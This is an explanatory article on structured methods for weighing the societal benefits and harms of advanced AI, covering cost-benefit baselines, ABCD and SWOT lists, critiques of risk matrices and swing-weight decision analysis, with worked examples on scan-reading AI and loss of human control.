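# Structured frameworks for assessing the societal benefits and harms of advanced AI

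## What an assessment of AI's benefits and harms has to settle

Structured frameworks for assessing AI are set procedures for judging whether the technology, or some use of it, will do society more good than harm. They range in difficulty from a sheet of paper with headings to an economic model. Governments, companies and researchers apply them to systems already in use and, increasingly, to advanced AI. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed skilled people across many kinds of mental work, and more capable systems that may follow.

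An assessment of AI's benefits and harms can help a government decide whether to fund, regulate or slow AI development, a company whether to release a model, and a citizen which of these choices to support. All three have to compare benefits and harms that differ in size, likelihood, timing and who receives them. A quicker diagnosis is a modest and fairly likely benefit that soon reaches a particular patient. A loss of human control over AI systems would be an enormous harm that may never happen, and it would fall on everyone, including people who never used the systems. When AI replaces a group of workers, they bear the loss at once, while customers and shareholders collect the savings.

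AI systems at the end of 2026 are capable enough to make all of these effects worth taking seriously. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task they can finish about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For software tasks, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to METR figures in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a study for British policymakers. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models lag behind on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom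 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who extends the coding results to management or medicine therefore needs a separate argument.

The Government Office for Science expects AI to bring both large benefits and large harms. Possible benefits include higher productivity, wider access to public services and faster scientific discovery. It also lists risks, including cyberattacks, systems that operate outside human control and, without government intervention, possibly existential harm.

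### Franklin's two columns

The list methods go back to a letter that Benjamin Franklin wrote from London in September 1772. Joseph Priestley, a chemist and minister, had asked him for advice on an offer to join the household of the politician Lord Shelburne. Franklin replied that he did not know enough to recommend a decision, but could explain how to make one.

Franklin called his method of making decisions "moral or prudential algebra". He divided half a sheet of paper into two columns, headed "Pro" and "Con", and filled them in over three or four days, since the considerations seldom all come to mind at once. Then he estimated their weights. Where a pro and a con seemed equal, he struck out both, and where one pro seemed equal to two cons, he struck out all three. He continued until he saw which side had something left. If another day or two of thought brought up nothing new of importance,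 he decided for that side. He admitted that the weights lacked the precision of algebraic quantities, but thought that having the whole matter in view helped him judge better and less rashly.

Priestley's choice suited the method unusually well. He knew that the alternative was to stay where he was. He and his family would bear most of the consequences, good and bad, and would do so within a few years. He could also account for likelihood implicitly, by giving a remote danger less weight than a probable one. None of these conditions carries over easily to advanced AI. Even striking out pros against cons becomes awkward, because one ability often produces both. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so an assessor has to ask who will use the model and how soon before weighing the two effects.

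Assessing technology became a public task much later. In 1966, a US House subcommittee published a report on the secondary impacts of technical innovations, according to FAS's *Document of the Day* (2009). *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (1972) created the Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress early indications of technology's "beneficial and adverse impacts". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 publications before Congress ended its funding in 1995, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later took up the work.

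### Seven questions

Any verdict on AI's benefits and harms rests on answers to seven questions, whether or not the assessor has written the answers down.

1. What is the object of the assessment: a technology, a system, a policy or a future?
2. Compared with what?
3. Which effects count?
4. How likely are they?
5. How large are they, and in what unit?
6. Who gains and who loses?
7. How do the effects combine into a verdict?

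People who seem to disagree about AI are often judging different things. A hospital that buys a program for reading scans is judging a system. A parliament that debates licences for AI developers is judging a policy, and someone who asks whether humanity would be better off with machines that outthink it is judging a technology or a future. An answer about one is poor evidence about another. For example, a thousand systems may each be harmless in their own settings but together eliminate most of the jobs in an occupation.

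An assessor also cannot simply split the value of a whole system among its parts. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance for appraising public spending and regulation, warns against this with the example of a new railway. The signals have no value without the track and stations, so assigning them a share of the railway's benefits is not credible. Under the same guidance, officials are to leave changes in national income out of their comparisons, partly because most proposals are too small to affect the economy. That rule is sensible for a road but fits advanced AI badly, because much of the disagreement about AI is over how much it will change the economy.

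### Baseline, probability and expected value

To answer "compared with what?", an assessment needs a baseline, the state of the world with which it compares the effects of AI. The UK government calls this "business as usual" and stresses that it does not mean doing nothing, because people and organisations go on pursuing their aims without the proposal. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are "deadweight", and only what the proposal adds to them counts in its favour.

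In an invented example, a health service is considering an AI system that reads scans for cancer. Its doctors now miss 100 cancers a year, but new scanners, already on order, will cut that number to 90, so the baseline is 90. With the AI system, the doctors will miss 60 if it works well and 130 if it works badly, perhaps because they come to trust it too much. The service estimates an 80% chance of the good outcome and a 20% chance of the bad one.

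To get the expected value, the assessor multiplies each possible result by its probability and adds up the products: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 130 = 74. That is 16 fewer missed cancers than the baseline of 90. Comparing the system with today's 100 would give a reduction of 26, but 10 of those are deadweight, meaning the reduction would have happened without the system.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the conclusion. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected number of missed cancers is 95, which is better than today's 100 but worse than the 90 that the new scanners would achieve alone. Measured against the correct baseline, which is the new scanners alone, the system stops being worthwhile once the probability of failure passes about 43%. The UK government calls this kind of threshold a "switching value" and asks officials to calculate it. For AI, a switching value is often more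 useful than a single estimate, because two people who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 43%.

For advanced AI as a whole, the baseline is much harder to fix. It could be a world without AI, a world that keeps today's models and develops no others, or a world in which a rival builds the same thing a year later. Developers sometimes defend a release by arguing that a competitor would soon have made a similar one. If they are right, most of the harm would have happened anyway, but so would most of the benefit, so they cannot discount the harm and still claim the benefit. The Government Office for Science leaves new UK government policy out of its account so that departments can test policies against it. The harms it describes are therefore part of a baseline for British policy rather than a forecast.

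Trials can provide probabilities for an AI system that reads scans, but no comparable record exists for a technology that has yet to arrive. The UK government acknowledges that estimating probabilities is often "challenging and subjective" even for ordinary projects. The Government Office for Science chooses not to estimate the likelihood of its future scenarios, which is defensible for a planning tool but means that nobody can calculate an expected value from them.

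Rare disasters are also hard to assess from an expected value or a likely range alone. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths has an expected value of 1,000 deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 1,000 people, so the expected value hides the fact that in 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody dies. A range that covers the most likely 90% of outcomes leaves out the disaster entirely, and the UK government cautions that such ranges often fail to capture extreme risks. Risk-averse people, who prefer a safe outcome to a gamble with the same average, will want to see both figures.

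### Whose effects, in what unit

Every assessment has to settle whose benefits and harms count, and over what period. British appraisals normally cover effects on residents of the United Kingdom, over 10 years for a regulation and 60 for a new building or railway, with longer periods by agreement with the Treasury. An appraisal of a rule for AI models would therefore give little weight to protecting people abroad, and none to preventing a disaster in the rule's twentieth year unless officials had agreed to extend the period. An assessment also has to settle which kinds of effect to include. The Congressional Research Service collected complaints about the old congressional office, including that it identified ethical and social implications inconsistently.

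An assessment also needs a unit for measuring the effects inside its boundary. Counting missed cancers is enough if the scan reader affects nothing else, but it may also save doctors' time, and then somebody must decide how many hours equal one missed cancer. Economists usually convert everything into money, including deaths. For deaths they use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount policymakers assign to risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Other methods use points on a scale. The UK government asks officials to express effects in money where they can, in other numbers where they cannot, and in words where they cannot quantify the effects at all. It treats effects on national security as generally impossible to price. Readers in a hurry look at the total and can miss harms that were left unpriced. This matters for AI because the harms hardest to price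 are among those people fear most.

Timing also affects how much a benefit or harm counts. Officials discount later costs and benefits, which means they give them less weight. The British rate starts at 3.5% a year and falls after 30 years, so a benefit of £1,000 counts as £842 if it comes in five years and about £51 if it comes in a century. Effects on life and health get a lower rate of 1.5%, which raises the figure for a century to about £226. Two assessors could agree on every fact about AI and still differ about twentyfold on the weight of a harm in the 2120s, if one applies the standard schedule and the other gives distant generations the same weight as people today.

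Totals also don't show who gains and who loses, which economists call the distribution of effects. For example, the scan reader might work less well for rural patients because the developer trained it mostly on images from city hospitals.

| Missed cancers per year | City patients | Rural patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| System works well (80%) | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| System works badly (20%) | 50 | 80 | 130 |
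| Expected value with the system | 18 | 56 | 74 |

The system still prevents 16 missed cancers overall, with 27 fewer among city patients and 11 more among rural ones. The total does not show this split, and it would not show compensation either. If the government taxed the firms that profit from AI and paid the money to workers who lost their jobs, the firms' loss would equal the workers' gain. The UK government therefore requires officials to show such transfers in a separate analysis of who ends up better or worse off. The gains from AI may be split very unevenly. The Government Office for Science expects a large proportion to go to the leading AI firms, their investors and those who control key inputs.

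The assessment must finally reach a verdict, and people who agree on every number can still disagree about that. Someone who adds up the effects will buy the scan reader, while someone who refuses to leave an already disadvantaged group worse off will reject it or insist that the developer retrain it on rural scans first. A very cautious health service might also decline, because of the one-in-five chance of 40 extra missed cancers. Franklin's procedure is a form of adding up, since enough pros can cancel any con. Many people would refuse to apply it to a risk of human extinction, and would set a limit that no amount of benefit can override. The UK government asks for a "balanced judgement" instead of choosing projects by their ratio of benefits to costs alone. This leaves room for unpriced effects, and also for the preferences of whoever makes the judgement.

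### The kinds of method

Cost-benefit models express the effects in a common unit and calculate whether, or how fast, society should go ahead. Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments collect probabilities from specialists or from people with good forecasting records. Scenario exercises describe several coherent futures, normally without probabilities. Studies of AI already in use compare people or firms that have it with similar ones that do not. Impact assessments review a particular system's likely effects, usually before it is deployed, and release frameworks tie a developer's decision to publish a model to evidence about its dangers. List methods are the closest to Franklin's. One of them, ABCD analysis, replaces his two columns with four (advantages, benefits, constraints and disadvantages) and may then score each entry.

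## The ABCD method and its scoring

ABCD analysis began as a way to judge business models, which are companies' plans for making money by providing something of value. Aithal, Shailashree and Kumar, three management researchers in India, proposed it in 2015 because they thought existing tools gave a broad picture of an institution but worked less well on a business model. They wanted a simple technique for studying whether a model would serve the company's stakeholders (everyone with an interest in the company) and make a lasting profit.

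The method soon spread to other subjects. *Study on ABCD Analysis Technique for Business Models, Business Strategies, Operating Concepts* (Aithal, 2015) extended it to strategies, ideas and whole systems, and listed early applications to working from home and the accreditation of Indian colleges. In 2023 Aithal used it to study super-intelligent machines. The method is easy to apply to new subjects because it needs no data, only people who can discuss the subject under four headings.

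### From issues to a table

The assessor starts by choosing the "determinant issues", the broad areas on which the subject's success or failure depends. For a business model, Aithal suggests eight: organisational, operational, employee, administrative, customer, technological, strategic, and environmental and social issues. For a system, the suggestions include its inputs, outputs and performance. The assessor can then divide each determinant issue into narrower "key issues".

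Next, a focus group looks for the factors that affect each issue and sorts these "affecting factors" into advantages, benefits, constraints and disadvantages. Aithal provides prompts, which for technological issues include security risks, cost, user-friendliness and recovery after a disaster.

Finally, the assessor identifies each factor's "constituent critical elements", which Aithal defines as the characteristics, conditions or variables that significantly affect the factor as long as they are maintained.

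Suppose a group is assessing AI systems that can do most of the research people do now. It picks drug discovery as a key technological issue, and someone suggests that AI will speed up medical research. The critical elements might be access to patient data, enough laboratories to test the new compounds, and regulators with the staff to review them. Listing these elements is probably the most useful step in the procedure, because it turns a hope into conditions that somebody can check. If the laboratories are already full, for example, faster discovery will lengthen the queue of compounds waiting to be tested without producing more medicines.

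A short version of the group's table might look like this:

| Determinant issue | Advantages | Benefits | Constraints | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | Faster medical research | – | Energy supply | Loss of human control |
| Employees | – | – | Skills shortage | Job loss |
| Customers | – | Cheaper services, access to expertise | – | Fraud |

The empty cells are also useful, because a facilitator can ask about them. This group listed no benefits for employees, for example, although researchers might be glad to hand over their dullest tasks.

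Everything in the table depends on who fills it in. Aithal accepts that the critical elements vary with the person doing the analysis, and the same must be true of the factors, since a group of hospital managers would be unlikely to list the same ones as a group of laboratory technicians. The procedure has no step for resolving these differences and does not require the group to look for evidence, although Aithal suggests that researchers could test the entries later through surveys or experiments.

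The working-from-home study illustrates the kind of conclusion the method produces. The researchers used a focus group to collect factors from the points of view of employers, employees, customers or students, and society. They judged the advantages and benefits stronger than the constraints and disadvantages, and concluded that home working might become more popular. Home working did become more popular, but largely because of a pandemic five years later, so its growth is weak evidence for the method.

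### What the four headings mean

Aithal never explains how an advantage differs from a benefit. The introduction comes closest, mentioning advantages and disadvantages to an organisation and benefits to its stakeholders. On that reading, a drug company that cuts its research costs gains an advantage, and a patient who gets a new medicine gains a benefit.

This works well enough for a company but not for a technology that affects a whole society. Society has no single organisation at its centre, and the drug company's shareholders are as much a part of society as the patients are. The UK government's appraisal guidance does not separate the two ideas. It defines a social benefit as a positive impact that one or more stakeholders perceive as an advantage.

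The overlap does little harm in an unscored list. But when the group adds up scores, it can count faster medical research twice, once as an advantage to laboratories and again as a benefit to patients.

Constraints are obstacles to getting the benefits, rather than harms. The UK government describes them as external considerations that limit which options are viable, such as legal requirements, ethical standards, social acceptability and timing. A shortage of electricity could stop people from using AI, but missing out on AI would leave them no worse off than before. If data centres drive up household electricity bills, the higher bills are a harm and should be listed separately under disadvantages.

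A constraint can also limit harms. The same shortage of electricity that delays new medicines would delay AI-assisted fraud. But Aithal pairs constraints against benefits and disadvantages against advantages, so a group that follows the method will treat a technology that is hard to introduce as though it were harmful. It would be more accurate to adjust every effect that depends on the constraint. If limited electricity cuts the use of AI by half, roughly half of the benefits and half of the harms remain, so the technology has less effect overall, but benefits that outweighed the harms before would still outweigh them.

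### SWOT and PESTLE

ABCD analysis resembles two older lists that companies use. SWOT analysis sorts factors into strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, and the SWOC variant replaces threats with challenges. According to Strategic Management Insight's *SWOT Analysis*, a guide for managers, a company can directly manage its strengths and weaknesses, which are internal, but can only anticipate and react to opportunities and threats, which come from outside. PESTLE analysis lists political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental factors without sorting them into good and bad.

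| Method | How it sorts factors | Original subject | What the factors are compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | By issue, then into two favourable and two unfavourable headings | A business model | Not specified |
| SWOT | Internal or external, favourable or unfavourable | A company | The company's competitors |
| PESTLE | By field | A company's surroundings | Not specified |

SWOT has one clear advantage over ABCD because it requires a comparison. Strategic Management Insight gives the example of a company with a 17% profit margin, which would be a strength in most industries but is a weakness if the company's competitors average 20%. ABCD has no such rule, so a group can write "faster medical research" without choosing a baseline.

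The comparison with competitors causes trouble when the subject is society, though. In a government's SWOT analysis of its national AI industry, a foreign laboratory's success would appear under threats, even if that laboratory's medicines saved lives in the government's own country. To judge whether AI is good for people in general, an assessor needs a list that doesn't favour one organisation over its rivals. ABCD can provide that once the assessor drops its business vocabulary.

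PESTLE is best treated as a checklist for finding factors, and Strategic Management Insight recommends using it to look for opportunities and threats. It could also fill a gap in ABCD analysis. Aithal's eight issues for a business model include no political heading, so a group that followed them closely might never discuss whether AI would help a government watch its citizens.

Aithal argues that ABCD factors are easier to classify than SWOT factors, because a SWOT factor such as a company's organisational structure can be a strength, a weakness or neither. The same ambiguity arises under ABCD headings unless the group writes down who is affected. Replacing researchers with AI, for example, can be an advantage to their employer and a disadvantage to the researchers.

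### Scoring the table

Every entry in an unscored ABCD table counts equally, so, as Aithal admits, "a minor disadvantage can balance a major advantage". Aithal offers an "advanced" version to correct this.

The group first gives each entry a weight for its importance, from 0.01 to 1, so that all the weights add up to 1. It then gives the entry a rating from 1 (minor) to 3 (major) or, for some entries, a probability from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The score is the product of the two numbers:

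score = importance × rating (or probability)

Aithal uses the scores mainly to rank factors by priority, but also says that comparing the weights lets the assessor decide how useful the subject is. The obvious way to compare them is to total the favourable and unfavourable scores separately and see which total is larger.

These rules match the "advanced SWOT" described by Strategic Management Insight almost word for word, and Aithal's text still mentions opportunities and threats in places. In SWOT, a company rates the size of its own strengths and weaknesses and the probability of outside opportunities and threats. ABCD analysis does not separate internal from external factors, so the assessor must guess whether the second number should measure the size of an effect or its likelihood.

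In the invented example, suppose that the group decides on probability and agrees on these numbers:

| Entry | Heading | Importance | Probability (1–3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | Advantage | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Cheaper services | Benefit | 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Access to expertise | Benefit | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| **Positive side** | | **0.45** | | **1.35** |
| Energy supply | Constraint | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
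| Skills shortage | Constraint | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Job loss | Disadvantage | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Fraud | Disadvantage | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Loss of human control | Disadvantage | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| **Negative side** | | **0.55** | | **1.05** |

The positive side scores 1.35 and the negative side 1.05, so the group would conclude that AI of this kind does more good than harm. But the loss of human control over AI comes out as a smaller concern than the supply of electricity, even though a sensible person might propose any of these weights and the group put more of the total weight on the negative side.

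### Testing the result

One way to test a score is to change an input and see whether the verdict changes as it should. Suppose the group becomes certain that people will lose control of the AI systems. It raises the probability rating from 1 to 3, which raises the entry's score from 0.15 to 0.45 and the negative total to 1.35. Under this scoring, a technology certain to take control away from humanity does as much good as harm. The same tie would result if the group read the second number as size instead of probability, rated this harm as major, and left the other ratings unchanged.

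The problem starts with the 0.15 weight for loss of control, which the group chose by rating its importance as a topic alongside others such as fraud and cheaper services. The group did not compare how bad losing control would be with how much good new medicines would do. For the two sides to score equally at the original probability rating, the weight would have to rise to about 0.35, with the others shrinking in proportion.

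The limits on the weights also prevent the group from expressing very large differences in importance. With eight entries and a minimum weight of 0.01 each, the heaviest can have at most 93 times the weight of the lightest. That may be enough to compare a company's brand with its staff turnover, but it is far too little to compare a more expensive train ticket with the end of human self-government.

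Next, suppose that the group lists medical research twice, once as an advantage to laboratories and once as a benefit to patients. The weights now add up to 1.20, so the group divides each one by 1.20 to make them sum to 1 again. The positive side rises to 1.625 and the negative side falls to 0.875. The lead grows from 0.30 to 0.75, even though the group has no new information about AI. Because the weights must sum to 1, every extra entry on one side also reduces the weight of the other.

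Opponents of AI could do the same by splitting fraud into fake invoices, fake voices and fake investment schemes, each with its own weight. The rules don't prevent this, since they don't say how finely to divide a factor. A group may also do it by accident. For example, "cheaper services" and "access to expertise" already overlap, because a cheaper lawyer is also more accessible.

The probability scale causes more serious errors. A 1-in-10 chance of disaster and a 1-in-1,000 chance can both receive a rating of 1, although the first is a hundred times as likely. Someone who believed the 1-in-10 figure would probably want strict controls on AI research, while someone who believed the 1-in-1,000 figure might put more effort into preventing fraud. At the top of the scale, an effect with a 90% chance gets only three times the rating of one with a 0.1% chance, although it is 900 times as likely.

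Aithal then advises researchers to focus on the highest scores and "ignore the factors that will not likely affect" the subject. In the example, this removes loss of human control entirely. After the group rescales the remaining weights, the positive side has about 1.59 and the negative side about 1.06.

For many companies this is reasonable advice. A manager has limited time, and if an unlikely event ruins the company, its customers can usually go elsewhere. Society cannot recover in this way from a permanent loss of control. Much of the disagreement about advanced AI concerns rare catastrophes, which the rule excludes before the comparison begins.

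### Cox on risk matrices

ABCD scores belong to a family of methods that multiply or otherwise combine rough categories. The best known is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. An assessor places each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour, from green through amber to red, indicates how urgently the risk needs attention. Organisations use these grids in many areas, such as terrorism, building projects and climate change.

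In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) studied the mathematical properties of risk matrices and noted that little rigorous research had checked whether they improve decisions. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which he called "range compression". This happens in the ABCD example, where two different chances of disaster share a rating of 1.

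Cox also showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a hypothetical company sets the line between low and high at 50% for likelihood and at a $50 million loss for severity. One fault in its AI system has a 70% chance of causing a $5 million loss, and another has a 40% chance of causing a $40 million loss. The matrix rates the first fault amber because its likelihood is high, and the second green because its likelihood and severity are both low. But the expected loss is $3.5 million for the first fault and $16 million for the second.

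If the more likely risks on a list are also milder, this can happen repeatedly. Cox found that when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, matrices can be "worse than useless", producing worse decisions than random choice. AI harms are likely to follow that pattern. Chatbots make minor factual mistakes every day, while the disasters that worry people most would be rare or might never happen.

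Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), an article for project managers, explains weak consistency, a minimum standard that Cox proposed, which requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The standard is modest because it allows any number of ranking errors involving the categories in between. The ABCD example doesn't meet even a loose version of it. If the chance of losing control is 1 in 10, few people would consider that a smaller problem than an electricity shortage, but it gets the lower score.

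Official matrices can produce equally odd results. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that combines five levels of likelihood with four levels of consequence. A catastrophe that will "almost never" happen scores 2.8, the same as a marginal loss that is "highly likely". An "unlikely" catastrophe scores 3.2, the same as a marginal loss that is "almost certain". These equal scores are right only if the catastrophe's greater severity exactly offsets its lower likelihood, and readers cannot tell from the labels alone whether it does.

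Wall's main objection was that measuring risk requires knowing how the decision-maker feels about the possible outcomes, as well as their likelihood and severity. In Wall's simulation of the cost of earthquakes over 20 years, a decision-maker who regarded any cost above 20 units as a loss would conclude that the risk was significant. If that threshold rose above about 27.8 units, the same decision-maker would conclude that it was not, although the simulated costs had not changed. A group makes a similar judgement, without stating it, when it colours in a matrix or agrees on ABCD weights.

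Categories also depend on how people understand words. Wall cited research in which people treated probabilities between zero and about 5% as zero. A focus group that rates a 3% chance of catastrophe as "low" may therefore assume it won't happen.

Cox recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for replacing them with numerical ranges and probability distributions. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like first, second and third in a race. On such a scale a 3 is higher than a 1 but not three times as much, so multiplying it by a weight has no clear meaning.

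### Swing weights

Specialists in decision analysis have a better way to handle weights and scores. Their method, multi-criteria decision analysis, compares several options against several criteria. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British officials, describes a standard form in which the analyst gives each option a value on each criterion, usually from 0 to 100, multiplies it by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results:

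V = (v₁ × w₁) + (v₂ × w₂) + (v₃ × w₃) + …

Here V is the option's overall value, each v is its value on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1, as in ABCD analysis. The two methods' formulas look similar, but the weights have a much more definite meaning in decision analysis.

A weight reflects the "swing" between the worst and best outcomes on a criterion. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a companion note for officials, illustrates this with buying a family car. If all the cars on offer are about equally safe, safety should have a small weight because it doesn't help the buyer choose between them, even though most buyers would call it very important and give it a heavy weight.

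To find the weights, a facilitator asks the group to imagine an option that is at its worst on every criterion, then choose the one criterion they would most like to move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points. Another swing that the group thinks matters half as much gets 50. The facilitator then divides each number by the total, so swings of 100, 50 and 50 points become weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

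The same question about AI can therefore need different weights in different decisions. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs for reading scans, and neither affects whether humanity keeps control of AI. The swing is zero, so loss of control should get no weight, however much the managers worry about it. For a government deciding whether to allow AI that can do most research work, the swing might run from people staying in charge to people losing control for good, and loss of control could outweigh everything else.

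The method also separates facts from preferences, which ABCD analysis does not. Subject specialists judge how each option would perform, using objective evidence where they can, and the people responsible for the decision judge how much the differences matter. An engineer might know how likely a safety system is to fail, but has no special authority on how to weigh that failure against jobs.

The criteria should also be independent. According to the Government Analysis Function, this means that the trade-off between any two criteria should not depend on how an option performs on a third. If a participant refuses to give a preference because "it depends", the criteria may not be independent. In the AI example, the value of cheaper services may depend on how many people still have an income, and the value of new medicines depends on whether people keep control of the systems that make them.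 The analyst should redefine such criteria before adding up any scores.

Finally, the analyst changes the uncertain inputs to see whether the ranking holds. In an example from *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, option A scores 85 points and option C scores 78.5. When the weight of one criterion rises from 50% to 60% and the weights of two others fall by 5 percentage points each, C leads by 83 to 82.5. The choice between A and C therefore depends on how much officials care about that criterion. The other two options are well behind in either case.

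Even in a careful calculation of this kind, a score of zero usually means the worst of the options compared rather than one with no merit, so only the differences between totals are meaningful. An option that scores 80 is not necessarily twice as good as one that scores 40. More caution still is needed with the ABCD example, where a total of 1.35 against 1.05 does not mean that AI does 29% more good than harm.

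The standard method also doesn't measure how the decision-makers feel about taking risks, an omission that matters for catastrophes. For decisions with serious consequences, the Government Analysis Function recommends expected utility, in which the analyst asks people which gambles they would accept and uses their answers to value each outcome.

### Loss of control, reworked

To rework the invented example along these lines, the group compares allowing AI that does most research work with keeping AI as it is today. It gives faster medical research 100 points and keeps the original proportions between the other weights, with 75 points each for cheaper services and job loss, and 50 each for access to expertise and fraud. It replaces the probability ratings with actual probabilities, 90% for a rating of 3 and 50% for a rating of 2. The group considers the energy supply and the skills shortage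 when it sets the 90%, and gives them no points of their own.

The benefits are then worth 0.9 × (100 + 75 + 50) = 202.5 points. The expected harm from job loss and fraud is (0.5 × 75) + (0.9 × 50) = 82.5 points. Leaving aside loss of control, the benefits exceed the expected harm by 120 points.

To value loss of control, the facilitator asks the group what risk of permanently losing control of AI it would accept, at most, to get all the gains in medical research for certain. If the answer is 1 in 50, the group is treating the loss as 50 times as bad as the medical gains are good, so the loss is worth minus 5,000 points. Its swing weight would be about 93% of the total, compared with the 15% that the group gave it under ABCD.

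A more cautious group might accept a risk of only 1 in 10,000. For that group, the loss is worth minus 1,000,000 points. The table shows each group's overall result in points.

| Chance of losing control | Group that would accept 1 in 50 | Group that would accept 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −380 | −99,880 |
| 1 in 1,000 | +115 | −880 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +120 | +110 |

The verdict now depends on the probability of losing control. The less cautious group would reject the AI if the probability were 1 in 10 but allow it at 1 in 1,000, whereas the ABCD score was the same in both cases. This group's switching value, the probability at which its verdict changes, is 120 ÷ 5,000, or 2.4%. The more cautious group's switching value is about 1 in 8,300.

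The calculation shows the two groups what they disagree about, though it still does not establish which group is right or what the real probability is. If both believe the chance of a loss of control is around 1 in 1,000, they should stop arguing over evidence and discuss how bad that loss would be. If both believe it is 1 in 10, each would reject the AI, so they have no practical disagreement.

Adding up the points also assumes that the medicines keep their full value in a world where people have lost control, which breaks the independence rule. The group could correct this by counting the other effects only in futures where people keep control. At a 1-in-10 chance of losing control, that would reduce the lead from 120 points to 108, too little to change any verdict in the table.

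Some people would refuse the gamble at any odds, because they want a limit that no benefit can override. The Government Analysis Function suggests building in such a limit by setting minimum standards and eliminating any option that fails them before scoring. A government could, for instance, consider only plans that keep the estimated risk of losing control below a fixed limit.

### When a simple list is enough

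The UK government recommends against simple "weighting and scoring", because the weights lack an objective basis and the result can be less transparent. An ABCD score that relies on importance weights has the same weakness. Officials may use multi-criteria decision analysis with swing weights, but only to narrow a long list of options. To choose from the shortlist, they need a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

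To do decision analysis properly, officials need a trained facilitator, options that are clear enough to compare, and at least half a day for all but the simplest workshop in which the group agrees on its scores. A small charity or town council that is just starting to think about a new kind of AI may have none of these, but it can still fill in an ABCD table in an afternoon.

Simple scoring also has experienced defenders. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) acknowledges that risk matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. But he finds that they keep a workshop on track and produce timely results, and that the discussion they provoke is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Governments also continue to use scores. Canada's, for example, uses a scored questionnaire to assess its automated decision systems.

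ABCD analysis is particularly good at including different stakeholders. Franklin's two columns contained whatever occurred to one person over a few days. A group that considers employees, customers, administrators and the environment in turn is less likely to forget one of them. People who would never read an economic model can also check whether their concerns are in the table.

These benefits come from the list and the discussion, so they don't require a total. A group that wants them without the method's errors can stop before the multiplication. For each entry, it can note who is affected and what the effect is compared with. It can also merge duplicates and move constraints next to the effects they limit. Unlikely catastrophes should stay in the table, with a range of probabilities instead of a 1.

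## Published lists of AI's benefits and harms

Researchers and governments have listed the effects of AI on schools, companies and society as a whole. They have taken their entries from search engines, chatbots, academic articles, panels of experts and members of the public. The choice of sources often affects what a list contains more than its headings do, since headings only sort the entries that somebody has suggested.

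### Aithal on super-intelligent machines

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2023), Aithal uses the term for machines that would surpass human intelligence, in general or in a particular area. Aithal collected published information using Google, Google Scholar and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, then sorted it under both the SWOC and the ABCD headings, from the points of view of various stakeholders.

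The abstract mentions precautions for using such machines but gives no score or overall verdict. The paper's subtitle refers to "predicted negative consequences", and an assessor who looks for these will find many. A long list of disadvantages in such a study is therefore weak evidence that the harms outweigh the benefits.

The SWOC headings also fit the subject poorly. A super-intelligent machine's ability to outthink people would be one of its strengths, but it is also the main reason people fear such machines.

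Chatbots are a doubtful source of entries because they learn from existing text and tend to repeat what people have often written. If ChatGPT, Bard and three articles all mention job loss, the assessor does not have five independent opinions, since both chatbots may have learned from those articles or similar ones. Chatbots are also less likely to mention effects that few people have written about, and these may include some of the most important effects of a technology that does not exist yet.

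Researchers have since experimented with chatbots as brainstorming partners. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes a prompt for generating one specific benefit of a given use of AI, with a core description of under 10 words, and another for generating a benefit related to existing content. A chatbot will nearly always produce a benefit, whether or not it is likely, and 10 words leave little room for a baseline. Asking for related benefits can also easily produce near-duplicates, which distort an ABCD score. The prompts could still help a group that has run out of ideas, as long as somebody checks each suggestion before adding it to the table.

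### ChatGPT in education

Farrokhnia, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *A SWOT analysis of ChatGPT*, drew their entries mainly from academic literature. They published the analysis in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, and found the following:

| Strengths | Opportunities | Weaknesses | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible answers | Easier access to information | No deep understanding | Poor grasp of context |
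| Self-improvement | Personalised learning | Difficulty judging the quality of answers | Cheating in exams |
| Personalised answers | Complex learning | Bias | Discrimination |
| Answers in real time | Less work for teachers | Weak higher-order thinking | Plagiarism |
| – | – | – | Decline in users' thinking skills |

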